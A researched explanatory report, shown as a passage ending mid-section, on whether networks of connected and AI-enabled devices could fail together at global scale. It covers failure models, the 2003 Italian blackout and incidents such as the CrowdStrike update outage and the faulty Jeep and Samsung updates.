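# Systemic risk from networks of connected, AI-enabled devices

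## What are networks of intelligent devices, and what is the claim about a global shutdown?

A connected device is a machine that senses or acts on the physical world and has a processor and a network link. Electricity meters, cars, factory robots, refrigerators and the inverters that feed solar power into the grid can all be connected devices. Many run the same software, depend on the same cloud services and send data over the same links, so a fault in any of these can affect many machines at once. Systemic risk, a term from finance, is the risk that such a fault disrupts a whole system and not only the machines or firms where it began.

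Prashanth Gangu (2018), of the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, wrote in a February *Harvard Business Review* article that growing reliance on intelligent, connected devices "is opening up the possibility of global-scale shutdowns", and that the risks from such devices would soon exceed those of natural disasters.

The argument was that manufacturers were putting tens of billions of sensors into everything from industrial robots to refrigerators, while the algorithms that act on the data were improving quickly. Gangu added that engineers would struggle to trace a large failure because the devices have so many points of connection and it can be unclear what rules an AI system is following. As a result, no company would be able to recover alone.

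That is an argument from plausibility, and Gangu offered no model, scenario, probability or date for "soon". The article's figures cover the cost of natural disasters in 2017, the capital that insurers hold and the number of devices, not the likelihood of a global shutdown. Oliver Wyman advises insurers, and Gangu urged them to offer new products for this risk, so the author had a professional reason to bring it to their attention. The claim is a hypothesis that could still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

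Gangu also left "global-scale" undefined. A workable definition of a global-scale shutdown is the loss of an essential function of connected devices on several continents at once, for long enough to disrupt basic services. Cars losing the ability to stream music would not count, because people could still drive them to hospital.

### One device, from sensor to operator

In a driverless taxi, for example, sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) collect data about the road. A processor in the car uses the data to estimate where the car is and what other road users will do next, and then selects a path. Actuators, the motors and valves that steer and brake the car, make it follow that path. The car repeats this loop many times a second on its own computer because a round trip over a mobile network would be too slow and unreliable for braking.

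The car shares much of its technology with other machines. Cars of the same generation usually carry the same set of sensors, and the satellite signal that helps to fix the car's position also serves ships, phones and farm machinery. The car's processor runs firmware, the stored software that operates a device's hardware. It also runs a learned model on top of the firmware, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. This model makes the taxi an AI-enabled device, and the other taxis in the fleet normally carry copies of it. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 3,067 cars with the same fifth-generation driving system, according to the news site EVMagz, which cited data filed with the US road-safety regulator.

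Several brands can also use the same software. The Chinese company Pony.ai uses one driving system in all three models of its seventh-generation robotaxi, which it developed with the carmakers BAIC, GAC and Toyota, according to its third-quarter results, Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Pony.ai's managers also expect the training behind that system to carry over between taxis and trucks. Its competitor WeRide has delivered more than 100,000 units of its driver-assistance software, across several car models on general sale, according to WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Engineers call this a monoculture, meaning that the same software, hardware or model is so widely used that one flaw is present in many places. The actuators are probably the least uniform part of the chain, since steering and brakes differ between vehicle models, although carmakers often buy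 them, firmware included, from the same large suppliers.

Dependence is more concentrated outside the car. A cloud service, meaning software on computers in a distant data centre, assigns rides, distributes maps and checks the identity of cars and customers. Unrelated businesses often rent computers in the same data centre, and the mobile network that links the car to it also carries everyone else's traffic. An update server sends over-the-air updates, meaning new software delivered through the network, often to a whole fleet. The car installs an update only if it carries a valid digital signature, so all the cars also depend on the same key that produces the signatures. The operator also employs remote assistance staff, who answer a driverless vehicle's requests for help over the network, for example when roadworks leave no obvious path.

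The control plane is the set of central servers and accounts from which an operator updates, commands or authorises its devices. A fleet is all the devices that run from one control plane, whoever owns them. For example, outside China, WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support, while local partners pay for the cars and handle the other operations. A register of owners would list several separate companies, even though one fault in their shared software could stop all their cars.

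The effect of a lost connection depends on a device's local fallback, meaning its ability to keep working or stop safely without its network or cloud service. A refrigerator with no connection still cools food. A factory robot generally keeps following its stored program. A driverless taxi may be able to pull over safely, but it is then out of service and may block traffic.

### How many devices there are

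The research firm IoT Analytics counted 18.5 billion connected devices (the "internet of things", or IoT) in 2024 and expected 21.1 billion by the end of 2025, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025). Salivio (2026) reported in *Enterprise IoT hits USD $324bn as AI drives autonomy* that the total did reach 21.1 billion, with businesses accounting for 45% of the connections.

Gangu quoted a much higher forecast from Juniper Research, of more than 46 billion devices, sensors and actuators in 2021. In 2025, IoT Analytics counted less than half that number. IoT Analytics projects 39 billion for 2030 and over 50 billion for 2035, so its count would reach 46 billion sometime in the early 2030s. The comparison is a little unfair to Juniper, because its total included individual sensors and actuators. A car contains many of both, so counting the car as a single device gives a lower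 total.

These totals can vary several-fold depending on the definition used. Saunders (2026), in *Operators must adapt their strategies to capture growing high-bandwidth IoT connectivity revenue*, put the number of IoT connections in 2025 at just over 4 billion, about a fifth of the IoT Analytics figure. Saunders was writing for the consultancy Analysys Mason about network operators' revenue from connections, and probably counted fewer kinds of connection. Neither total separates AI-enabled devices from devices such as thermostats that follow fixed rules. IoT Analytics (2026) describes the move of AI into edge devices, which process data on the spot, as the hardware shift of 2026 and the years after, so the AI-enabled share is probably rising, though from an unknown level.

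Counts of robots are firmer. The International Federation of Robotics, or IFR (2026), put the number of industrial robots in use worldwide at 5 million in 2025, up 9% in a year, after factories installed more than 600,000 new ones. Around 2 million are in China, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). IFR uses the international standard definition of an industrial robot, which is essentially an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement. A robot can meet this definition without a network link or a learned model, so the number of connected industrial robots is at most 5 million and could be much lower.

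There are far fewer robotaxis. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also gives a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, with a target of 3,500 for the year, and WeRide had more than 2,300 a month later. Together the three companies ran a little over 9,000. The world total is higher because it includes Baidu's Apollo Go. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's third-quarter results, shows that Apollo Go reached 30 cities and drove about 34 million kilometres that quarter, but doesn't give the number of cars.

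The total number of devices worldwide matters less to a claim about shutdowns than the size of the largest group with something in common, such as a control plane. A few million devices on one control plane would be much easier to stop together than 21 billion spread across thousands of unrelated ones.

### Three ways of failing together

Common parts deserve so much attention because they can make many devices fail at once. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 cars, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on any given day. If the breakdowns are independent, the operator loses one car a day on average, and a day with more than ten losses would happen about once in a hundred million days. Now suppose the cars never break down individually, but a bad update stops all of them on one day in a thousand. The average is still one car a day, but the operator loses the entire fleet about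 once every three years.

Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if they were independent. An operator cannot predict them from the average failure rate alone. Three mechanisms produce them.

In a common-cause failure, many devices fail at once because they share a fault, without one failure causing the next. In the bad update example, no car causes another to fail, and a car that didn't get the update keeps driving.

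In a cascading failure, each failure makes further failures more likely. When one power line trips, its current moves to neighbouring lines. If those lines were already near their limits, they overheat and trip too, pushing more current onto the remaining lines. Lines can fail this way without being defective or sharing any software.

Contagion is the spread of malicious code from one device to another. A hijacked security camera might search the network for others with the same weakness and copy the code to them. Each newly infected camera could then do the same.

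Different things limit the damage from each type of failure. A common-cause failure can affect only devices that carry the fault, and an operator can keep their number small by releasing updates in stages. A cascade stops when it reaches components with enough spare capacity, or when somebody disconnects the failing part from the rest. Contagion can spread only to devices that the code can reach and that have a weakness it can exploit. Investigators can often tell the three apart by timing. Common-cause failures begin at roughly the same moment, or whenever each device installs the faulty software, while cascades follow the path of the load and contagion follows network connections.

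One event can combine them. If a faulty update switched off a large number of car chargers in the same second, the update would be the common cause, and the sudden drop in demand could start a cascade in the power grid. Gangu mixed the three without naming them, although evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The article refers to faulty products that companies would have to recall, a "cascading set" of shocks, and an "AI infection" that one company might catch from another.

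### Four measures of a shutdown

Reports of large failures tend to give the most striking number. Four measures make incidents comparable with one another and with Gangu's claim: the share of devices lost, the geographic reach, the duration, and whether recovery requires replacing hardware.

The share lost is the number of devices that stopped divided by the number that could have stopped, so it depends largely on which devices are counted in the second number. If every Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide robotaxi stopped tonight, the loss would be 100% of those three fleets but about one in 2.3 million of the world's connected devices. Neither figure is a good measure of the harm. It is more useful to compare the stopped devices with all devices that do the same job in the same place, including older ones with no network link, because people would fall back on the ones that still worked. For example,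 robotaxi passengers in most cities could still call a taxi with a driver.

Geographic reach means the countries and continents where devices fail at the same time. It doesn't always match the share of devices lost. A fault confined to industrial robots in China could remove roughly two-fifths of the world's stock. WeRide's fleet is tiny by comparison, but it has vehicles in China, the Gulf and Europe, so a fault in its software could affect two continents with few people noticing.

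Duration is the time from the loss of the function to its return. Since the last few devices can take weeks to repair, the time until half of them work again is often more informative than the time until all of them do. What counts as long depends on the service. Few people would notice if electricity meters stopped sending readings for a day, but a day without electricity would be an emergency for anyone on a ventilator at home. A global-scale shutdown has to be large on all three measures at once, which rules out both a twenty-minute outage on every continent and a month-long outage in a single factory.

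How long a shutdown lasts depends strongly on whether devices must be physically replaced. In the easiest case, an operator reverses the fault remotely from the control plane. That works only if the devices can still start and reach the update server, and a bad update may have left them unable to do either. Otherwise a technician has to visit each device, and the speed of recovery depends on the number of technicians. Recovery is slowest when hardware is damaged, because it then depends on how fast factories can make new units. At the 2025 rate of about 600,000 installations a year, replacing all 5 million industrial robots would take about eight years. The real figure would be lower, since manufacturers would surely raise output and a new control unit might often be enough. Even a tenth of that time would be about ten months, whereas a remote repair can take hours.

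## How does a small failure become a large one?

Most faults in connected devices stay small. If a meter stops reporting, the other meters keep working and a technician replaces it. Researchers have built several models of the faults that spread, and these models give different results on some basic questions, such as whether extra connections make a system safer. Much of the difference comes from the models' assumptions about how one failure leads to another.

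### Backups with a shared fault

The simplest model covers common-cause failures. Suppose an operator has three backup servers, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But suppose a tenth of each server's failures come from a fault that all three share, such as an expired security certificate. That fault occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures coincide with probability 0.009³, less than one in a million, which hardly changes the total. The operator therefore loses all three servers about one time in a thousand, a thousand times as often as if the failures were independent.

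A fourth server of the same kind would barely help. If failures were independent, it would cut the risk to one in a hundred million, but the shared fault would still stop all four servers one time in a thousand. Reducing the proportion of failures that are shared from a tenth to a hundredth would help more, cutting the risk to about one in ten thousand. This is why engineers who need very reliable backups often buy them from different manufacturers. Even then, the proportion of shared failures is hard to estimate, since two products may contain the same software library or get the time from the same clock.

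### Failures that cause more failures

A branching process is the simplest model of a cascade. Suppose each failure causes λ further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to λ failures in the next round, λ² in the round after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ).

If each failure directly causes an average of λ further failures, and λ is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − λ) failures, including the first. The total is 2 when λ is 0.5, 10 when λ is 0.9 and 100 when λ is 0.99. A system can therefore seem safe for years while λ rises slowly, and then produce much larger cascades after a small further increase.

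When λ, the average number of further failures that each failure causes, is above 1, a cascade can grow until it runs out of devices, but it can also die out by chance. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, about 82% of cascades die out when λ is 1.1, and about 42% do when λ is 1.5. A record of small incidents that all stopped on their own is therefore weak evidence that λ is below 1.

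For the borderline case, where λ is exactly 1, *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) describes a power law of cascade sizes, in which most cascades are small but a few are enormous. With the exponent the paper gives, a cascade at least a hundred times as large is only about ten times as rare. An average from a short record would be almost useless here, because a single later cascade could outweigh all the recorded ones combined.

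### Overload

The effect of a failure often depends on which component fails and where its work goes, which a branching process ignores. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) models this dependence using a network of linked nodes, such as power stations or internet routers. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic by the shortest route, and a node's load is the number of these routes that pass through it. Each node can carry its normal load plus a fixed margin. When a node fails, traffic moves to new routes. Any node this overloads also fails, and the calculation repeats until no overloaded nodes remain.

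Motter and Lai simulated this on networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few hubs had far more links than the rest. When each node could carry 20% more than its normal load, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry double its normal load, the main connected part of the network shrank by over 20%. Removing a node at random did almost nothing, because most nodes carry little traffic. The weakness came from the hubs, since a network in which every node had exactly three links had no cascade with only 5% spare capacity, while a network with hubs and the same spare capacity shrank to less than a tenth of its size.

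The links that overload can be far from the link that failed first, as *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) shows with an example from a version of the same model. An operator who watches only the neighbours of a failed component could miss the next failure.

Motter and Lai also tested their model on a map of the western US power grid, with 4,941 nodes. Losing a single heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its original size, even when each node could carry twice its normal load. This result is less alarming than it looks, because the model sends everything along the shortest route, while electricity divides among all available paths according to their resistance. The loads in a real grid therefore differ from those in the model.

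Connected devices can overload one another only if they take over the work of those that fail. When a hundred refrigerators break, the others don't have to cool more food. But the servers that refrigerators connect to may well share work, so a cascade of failures among the servers could cut off millions of appliances.

### Thresholds

In 2002 the network scientist Duncan Watts published a model in which a node fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. A wireless electricity meter that relays its readings through nearby meters could behave like this, losing contact when too few of them still work. With a threshold of one quarter, a meter with four neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, but a meter with five survives one failure, since that is only a fifth of its neighbours.

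*Local cascades induced global contagion*, a study of how people adopt online services, explains that Watts called a node vulnerable if the failure of one neighbour is enough to bring it down. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* gives Watts's condition for a single failure to spread through a large random network. In the simple case where every node has exactly four links, a failure that reaches a vulnerable node through one link can spread through the other three. If a fraction ρ of the nodes are vulnerable, each failure causes an average of λ = 3ρ more. A large cascade becomes possible when λ exceeds 1, which happens when more than a third of the nodes are vulnerable.

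Extra links can protect a node in this model, because each neighbour then makes up a smaller share of the total. Hubs help too. *Heuristic Strategies for Persuader Selection in Contagions on Complex Networks* reports Watts's finding that a network is more stable when the number of links varies from node to node, and less stable when thresholds vary. In Motter and Lai's overload model, however, hubs made the network fragile. To tell whether hubs are a danger, an analyst therefore has to know how the devices fail as well as how they are connected.

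All of this assumes that one node fails first. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that if enough nodes fail at the start, a large cascade follows whatever the threshold. A faulty update could cause that many failures in a few minutes. Thresholds that would easily contain an ordinary breakdown may therefore offer no protection when many devices fail from the same cause.

### Two networks that need each other

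Percolation theory describes how a network breaks into disconnected pieces as nodes fail at random. It assumes that the surviving nodes work only if they still belong to one large connected cluster. The same mathematics applies to stalled cars that cut a city's streets into separate pieces. In a large random network, a main cluster exists as long as the fraction of surviving nodes is greater than one divided by the average number of links per node. With an average of four links, more than 1/4 of the nodes must survive.

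In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) modelled interdependent networks, meaning networks that each need the other to work. They considered a power network and a communication network of equal size. Each power station needs one communication node to control it, and that node needs the station for electricity, so if either fails, the other fails immediately. A station or node also fails if it loses its connection to the main cluster of its own network.

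Suppose a random 40% of the power stations fail. This cuts off some of the other stations, so they stop too, as do the communication nodes paired with them. Those losses cut off more communication nodes, whose power stations then stop, and so on. In a pair of random networks with four links per node, the share of nodes still working falls from 60% to about 53%, then 43%, 39% and 36%, and keeps falling until none work.

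Buldyrev and colleagues showed that the critical fraction for two coupled networks is about 2.46 divided by the average number of links per node. With an average of four links, it is 0.61. A single network can then lose up to three-quarters of its nodes at random and keep a main cluster, but the coupled pair collapses after losing about 39%. The table below gives the share of nodes still working in each case, calculated from the model's equations.

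| Nodes that survive the initial failure | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network fades gradually to nothing, while the coupled pair drops from about 31% to zero at the critical point. The reason is visible in the equations. Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, and S the fraction that still work at the end. In a single network, a node works if it survived and has at least one link to the main cluster. With four links on average, the chance that none of its links leads to the cluster is e^(−4S), which gives

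S = p(1 − e^(−4S)).

When S is small, the right-hand side is roughly 4pS. A small cluster can therefore sustain itself as long as 4p is greater than 1, which is the branching condition again. As p falls towards 1/4, the cluster can shrink continuously to zero.

In the coupled pair, a node needs a link to the main cluster in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other network. Both conditions have to hold, so the bracket is squared:

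S = p(1 − e^(−4S))².

Now the right-hand side is roughly 16pS² when S is small, and squaring a small number makes it much smaller. Suppose 1% of nodes belong to the cluster and no others have failed from outside causes, so p = 1. In the single network, about 4% of nodes would have a link to that cluster, enough to sustain it. In the coupled pair, only about 0.15% would have the links they need in both networks, so the cluster would shrink. Because small clusters can't survive, no cluster remains once the networks can no longer support a large one.

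An operator who watched the number of working nodes would get little warning. More than a third of the nodes still work at 62% survival, but none do at 60%. However, the collapse may take many rounds. In their 2009 preprint, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that the number of rounds grows steeply near the critical point. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts. It could be a second or a day, and if it were a day, people would have time to step in.

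The model makes strong assumptions. Each node depends completely on a single partner and fails as soon as that partner fails, with no battery or manual control to keep it running. A region cut off from the main cluster counts as failed even if it has its own power station and control room. A driverless taxi that can't start without permission from a server is fairly close to the first assumption, but the dependence runs in only one direction, since the server doesn't depend on the taxi.

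### Connections that reduce the damage

Brummitt and colleagues reached a very different result by changing what a connection does. In their sandpile model, grains of sand, representing load, fall at random on the nodes of a network. A node that holds too many grains topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. The team simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each, with three links per node, and varied the number of links between the two networks.

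A few links between the networks made each one safer. As the chance that a node had a link to the other network rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the probability that a cascade would topple at least half of a given network fell by about 70%, because the neighbouring network absorbed excess load, usually without passing it back. Beyond that point, adding links made large cascades more common again, because load could return more easily and the whole system could hold more of it. Sparse links had a similar benefit in a model of two real grids in the southeastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them.

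However, the largest cascades across both networks combined grew with every added link, although only by about as much as the extra load. An operator who connects to a neighbour for protection may therefore make the worst case slightly worse for everyone. Brummitt and colleagues acknowledge that the sand in their model doesn't obey the laws of electric current, so their 0.075 is not a target for real grids.

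The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of connection. Buldyrev and colleagues modelled links that a node can't work without, while Brummitt and colleagues modelled links that let a node pass on its excess load. Two data centres that can take over each other's traffic resemble Brummitt's sandpile model. A lock that opens only after a remote server replies is closer to Buldyrev's model of coupled networks.

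Communication links can also help people stop a cascade. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2014; preprint of an article published in 2017) makes this its main point. It uses a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, 2,886 lines and transformers, and simplified power-flow physics, then adds a communication network with a control centre. Every simulated minute, the centre collects readings from the nodes it can reach and calculates the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloaded lines.

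Korkali and colleagues removed a random 5% of the nodes and varied how many of the grid's nodes had a communication link. When the communication equipment had reliable batteries, more links always made the grid more robust. The same was true when the equipment could lose power, with a probability equal to the share of local demand that the grid had stopped serving. More links did harm only when losing a communication node immediately shut down the power equipment beside it. Korkali's team also ran Buldyrev and colleagues' model for comparison, and in that model more links always did harm.

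Without a communication network, the Polish grid was much more fragile in the physical model than in a threshold model like Watts's. But the grid's performance worsened gradually as the initial damage grew, with no sharp tipping point.

Korkali and colleagues call the harmful case extreme and unrealistic, because the electricity industry designs its equipment to avoid it. That is a reasonable argument for power stations, but makers of consumer devices don't follow the same standards, and some products stop working when their cloud service stops. The simulated control centre also chooses the best available action every time. A real one can send out a faulty update or a wrong command, which would spread damage through the links that were meant to contain it.

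### Did the 2003 Italian blackout work this way?

Buldyrev and colleagues presented their 2010 model as an explanation of the blackout in Italy on 28 September 2003. The blackout affected more than 56 million people in Italy and parts of Switzerland and stranded 30,000 on trains, according to Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow. In the paper's account, the shutdown of power stations caused communication nodes to fail, which caused more power stations to break down. If that account is right, the blackout was a real case of the abrupt collapse in the model, on the scale of a whole country.

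UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), from the association of grid operators in continental Europe, traces the blackout to two Swiss power lines. At 03:01 a heavily loaded line sagged towards a tree. Current jumped from the line to the tree, and the line disconnected. Attempts to switch it back on failed. Other lines took over its load, and the load on one of them rose to about 110% of its rated capacity, a level it could sustain for roughly 15 minutes.

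The Swiss coordination centre telephoned its Italian counterpart at 03:11 and asked it to cut imports by 300 megawatts. Italy had done this by 03:21, but the cut wasn't enough. At 03:25 the second line also sagged into a tree. The remaining lines to Italy then overloaded and switched off automatically, and about 12 seconds later the country was disconnected from the European grid.

Italy had been importing about a quarter of the power it was using, so demand now far exceeded supply. The grid's frequency dropped, and power stations began to disconnect. Two and a half minutes after the separation, the whole system collapsed. UCTE's main reasons for the blackout are the failure to reconnect the first line, the slow and inadequate response to the overload, the instability of the Italian grid and the trees. UCTE doesn't list a breakdown in communication equipment among the main reasons.

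UCTE represented the companies whose conduct was under review, so its judgement about blame deserves some caution. The French and Italian regulators were harsher on the Swiss operators. But the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compared the main inquiries and found that they agree on the sequence of events. The Italian regulator attributed the spread of the blackout within Italy to power stations that disconnected too early and automatic systems that failed to cut enough demand. Berizzi's engineering analysis, *The Italian 2003 blackout* (2004), also points to the loss of imports and the inadequate cuts in demand.

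The communication equipment lost power more than four hours after the grid collapsed, so this failure can't have caused the collapse, but it did delay the recovery. According to the regulator's findings, which JRC reproduces, the equipment for controlling the grid remotely had no power from 08:00 to 14:40 because its emergency supply was inadequate. Engineers had to use a satellite system and operate switches by hand. Power returned to nearly all of the north before 08:00, the centre around 12:00, the rest of the mainland at 17:00 and Sicily at 21:40.

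The mistake seems to have come from a citation. For their account of the blackout, Buldyrev and colleagues cite *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008). That paper says that communication failures weakened control of the grid, but it places the effect in the "restore phase".

Rosato and colleagues modelled how faults in the Italian grid would affect a 39-node internet network for universities and research institutes. In their model, damage passes from the grid to the internet but never back. They found that small disturbances in the grid could badly disrupt the internet network, but this was partly because they assigned the whole network the worst possible delay whenever any internet node became unreachable.

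Engineering papers then repeated the story. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (Parandehgheibi and Modiano, 2013) and *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (2015) both use the Italian blackout as a real example of a cascade between power and communication networks. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) use a general version, in which power cuts cause internet outages that cause more power cuts. They also argue that a defect in a widely used AI model could reappear in the many products built on it. This would be a common-cause failure, which requires no feedback between networks.

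The Italian case removes the best-known evidence that real networks behave as Buldyrev and colleagues describe. It doesn't refute their mathematics, which shows what would happen if two networks depended on each other completely and immediately. The blackout fits a load model much better, in which one line's load overwhelmed the next and generators then tripped as the frequency fell. Interdependence made the blackout last longer but did not make it spread. The longer duration still matters for a claim about shutdowns because it is part of the harm.

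The North American blackout six weeks earlier is better evidence that computer faults can help a blackout spread. A supervisory system at the utility FirstEnergy and a diagnostic tool at the regional grid operator failed at the same time, JRC reports, and the operators didn't realise how serious the situation was. The damage spread only from the computers to the grid, since no power cut had disabled the computers first.

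### What to measure before using a model

These models can't give a probability for a real fleet until somebody measures their inputs. For common-cause failures, the crucial input is the share of failures that devices have in common. An operator can estimate this share from incident records, but the records may not include rare faults. An inventory of shared software, certificates, cloud accounts and time sources would at least show how many devices a single fault could reach.

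To assess the risk of cascades, researchers need to measure λ, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. The estimate must be precise, because a λ of 0.95 implies an average of 20 failures per incident, while 0.99 implies 100. Blackout records are long enough for researchers to attempt this for power grids, but a robotaxi fleet that is only a few years old has no comparable history. The fleet's λ may also change with the time of day or after a software update, so an average over the year could hide the hours when it is dangerously high.

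The overload models require data on each component's spare capacity and on where its load goes if it fails. Cloud companies know much of this about their own data centres but have little reason to publish it. Customers who pay for two supposedly independent services may not know that both would move their traffic to the same place after a failure.

The most neglected input is how strongly devices depend on a service, meaning how many stop when it stops and how soon. Rosato and colleagues assumed that an internet node would switch off when its local power supply fell below 75% of normal, an intermediate value they chose because they had no realistic figure. For many connected devices, the manufacturer could replace such a guess with a simple test, disconnecting a sample from the cloud and recording how long each device keeps doing its job. The test should include a restart, since a device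 that runs for weeks without a connection may still need a connection to switch back on.

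## Can one faulty update, certificate or clock stop devices everywhere?

The largest accidental failures so far have stopped only devices that share one product or service, though sometimes on several continents at once. Security specialists warned about shared software long before household appliances were connected to networks.

### The argument against monoculture

The best-known warning came from Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, a report for the Computer & Communications Industry Association. They argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly made every security risk larger. In a passage quoted in *The Cost of Principle* (2003), they wrote that society had to depend less on one vendor's operating system to keep critical infrastructure from being "disrupted in a single blow". The association had an interest in that conclusion because its members included competitors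 of Microsoft. The idea is older than the report. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer says that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" for this problem, in 1997.

The usual objection is that uniform software is also easier to repair. If every device runs the same program, one company can fix a flaw for all of them and can afford a large team to look for flaws. Ten smaller companies would each have to find and fix their own, and some might never do it.

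Dividing devices among several products replaces a rare, very large failure with more frequent small ones. Suppose each product has a 1% chance per year of a fault that stops every device using it. If all devices use one product, they all stop together about once a century. If they are split equally among ten products with independent faults, the average loss is still 1% of devices a year, and the chance that all ten products fail in the same year is practically zero. But the chance that at least one fails rises to almost 10% a year. Diversity is worth having if the large failure does more than ten times the harm of a small one, for example because nobody has a working device to fall back on.

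Microsoft later tried to get some benefits of diversity while keeping a uniform product. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code differently on different machines to resist viruses and worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). An attack that works on one computer may then fail on the next. But scrambling offers little protection against a faulty update, because every copy still carries out the same wrong instructions.

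### An update that stopped 8.5 million computers

The objection also depends on the system for delivering fixes being safe. On 19 July 2024, that system caused the failure. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. New versions of Falcon go through long tests, including Microsoft's certification. CrowdStrike sends Falcon files of detection rules separately and much faster, so that it can respond to new kinds of attack.

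CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule introduced in February 2024, which had 21 fields although the Falcon program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This caused no harm at first because every rule used in testing and in the first months of operation accepted any value in the last field. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value there. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read memory past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The tool that checked new rules had passed this one because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

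CrowdStrike didn't release such rules in stages at the time, so nothing limited the fault to a small first group of customers. Microsoft estimated that it hit 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. The effects were still severe because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services, according to Microsoft's explanation quoted by GeekWire. The dominance of Windows was therefore only part of the problem, and the dangerous monoculture was the much smaller group of important organisations that had all bought the same security product.

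Repair was slow because Falcon's driver loads early, while Windows is still starting. A computer with the faulty file could crash again before it downloaded a corrected one. Somebody had to start it in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to do this on each computer unless they could automate it. Microsoft released a tool that ran from a USB stick to speed up the work, according to SecurityWeek, but someone still had to be at the machine.

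By 29 July, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its level before the update. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was almost complete after ten days. Most of these machines were probably office computers and servers, which have a keyboard and somebody nearby who can use it. The same fault in electricity meters or roadside sensors would take much longer to repair by hand.

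Falcon also contains machine-learning models, but they played no part in the crash. CrowdStrike describes the rule files as separate from them.

### Updates to cars and appliances

A faulty update can be more dangerous in a moving machine. On 10 October 2025, Jeep sent an over-the-air update to the entertainment and navigation system in its 4xe plug-in hybrids. Some Wrangler owners then lost power while driving, and others needed a tow, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*.

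The manufacturer, FCA US, explained the fault in a filing with the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710*, 2025). The update could disrupt messages between the module that links the car to outside networks and the processor that controls the hybrid engine. If the processor then reset on the road, the car could lose drive power without warning. The case illustrates hidden dependence, since few drivers would expect an update to the entertainment system to affect the engine.

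FCA US used its update records to identify 24,238 cars and estimated that 100% of them had the defect, meaning that they all had the faulty software. Many may never have lost power. By 15 October the regulator had more than 200 complaints and FCA US had 235 records that might relate to the fault. Even if each concerns a different car, they cover only about 2% of the cars identified, although some drivers probably told nobody. FCA US knew of no crashes or injuries. By 17 October it had prevented further losses of power by changing a setting on its own servers, which was possible because the cars could still receive instructions.

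On 22 September 2026, Samsung sent the wrong software to some refrigerator owners in South Korea while testing an update, according to NewsTomato's *삼성냉장고 업데이트 후 작동 중단…추석 앞두고 ‘날벼락’* (2026). Some refrigerators stopped cooling, and neither unplugging them nor switching off the circuit breaker helped, so owners had to wait for a technician. Samsung halted the update and aimed to finish repairs by 24 September, the day before the Chuseok holiday. Some repair visits slipped into October, according to *Samsung's disastrous firmware update bricks refrigerators ahead of South Korean holiday* (Morales, 2026). *Samsung accidentally freezes its smart fridges with a software update* (Simons, 2026) reports that, according to users, technicians were replacing the main circuit board.

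Disconnecting one of these refrigerators from the internet would not have revealed the danger, because the update changed the software that ran the appliance. One owner saved food by moving it to a kimchi refrigerator, an appliance common in Korean homes. Samsung didn't publish the number of broken refrigerators in its first statements, so the share of its fleet that broke is unknown.

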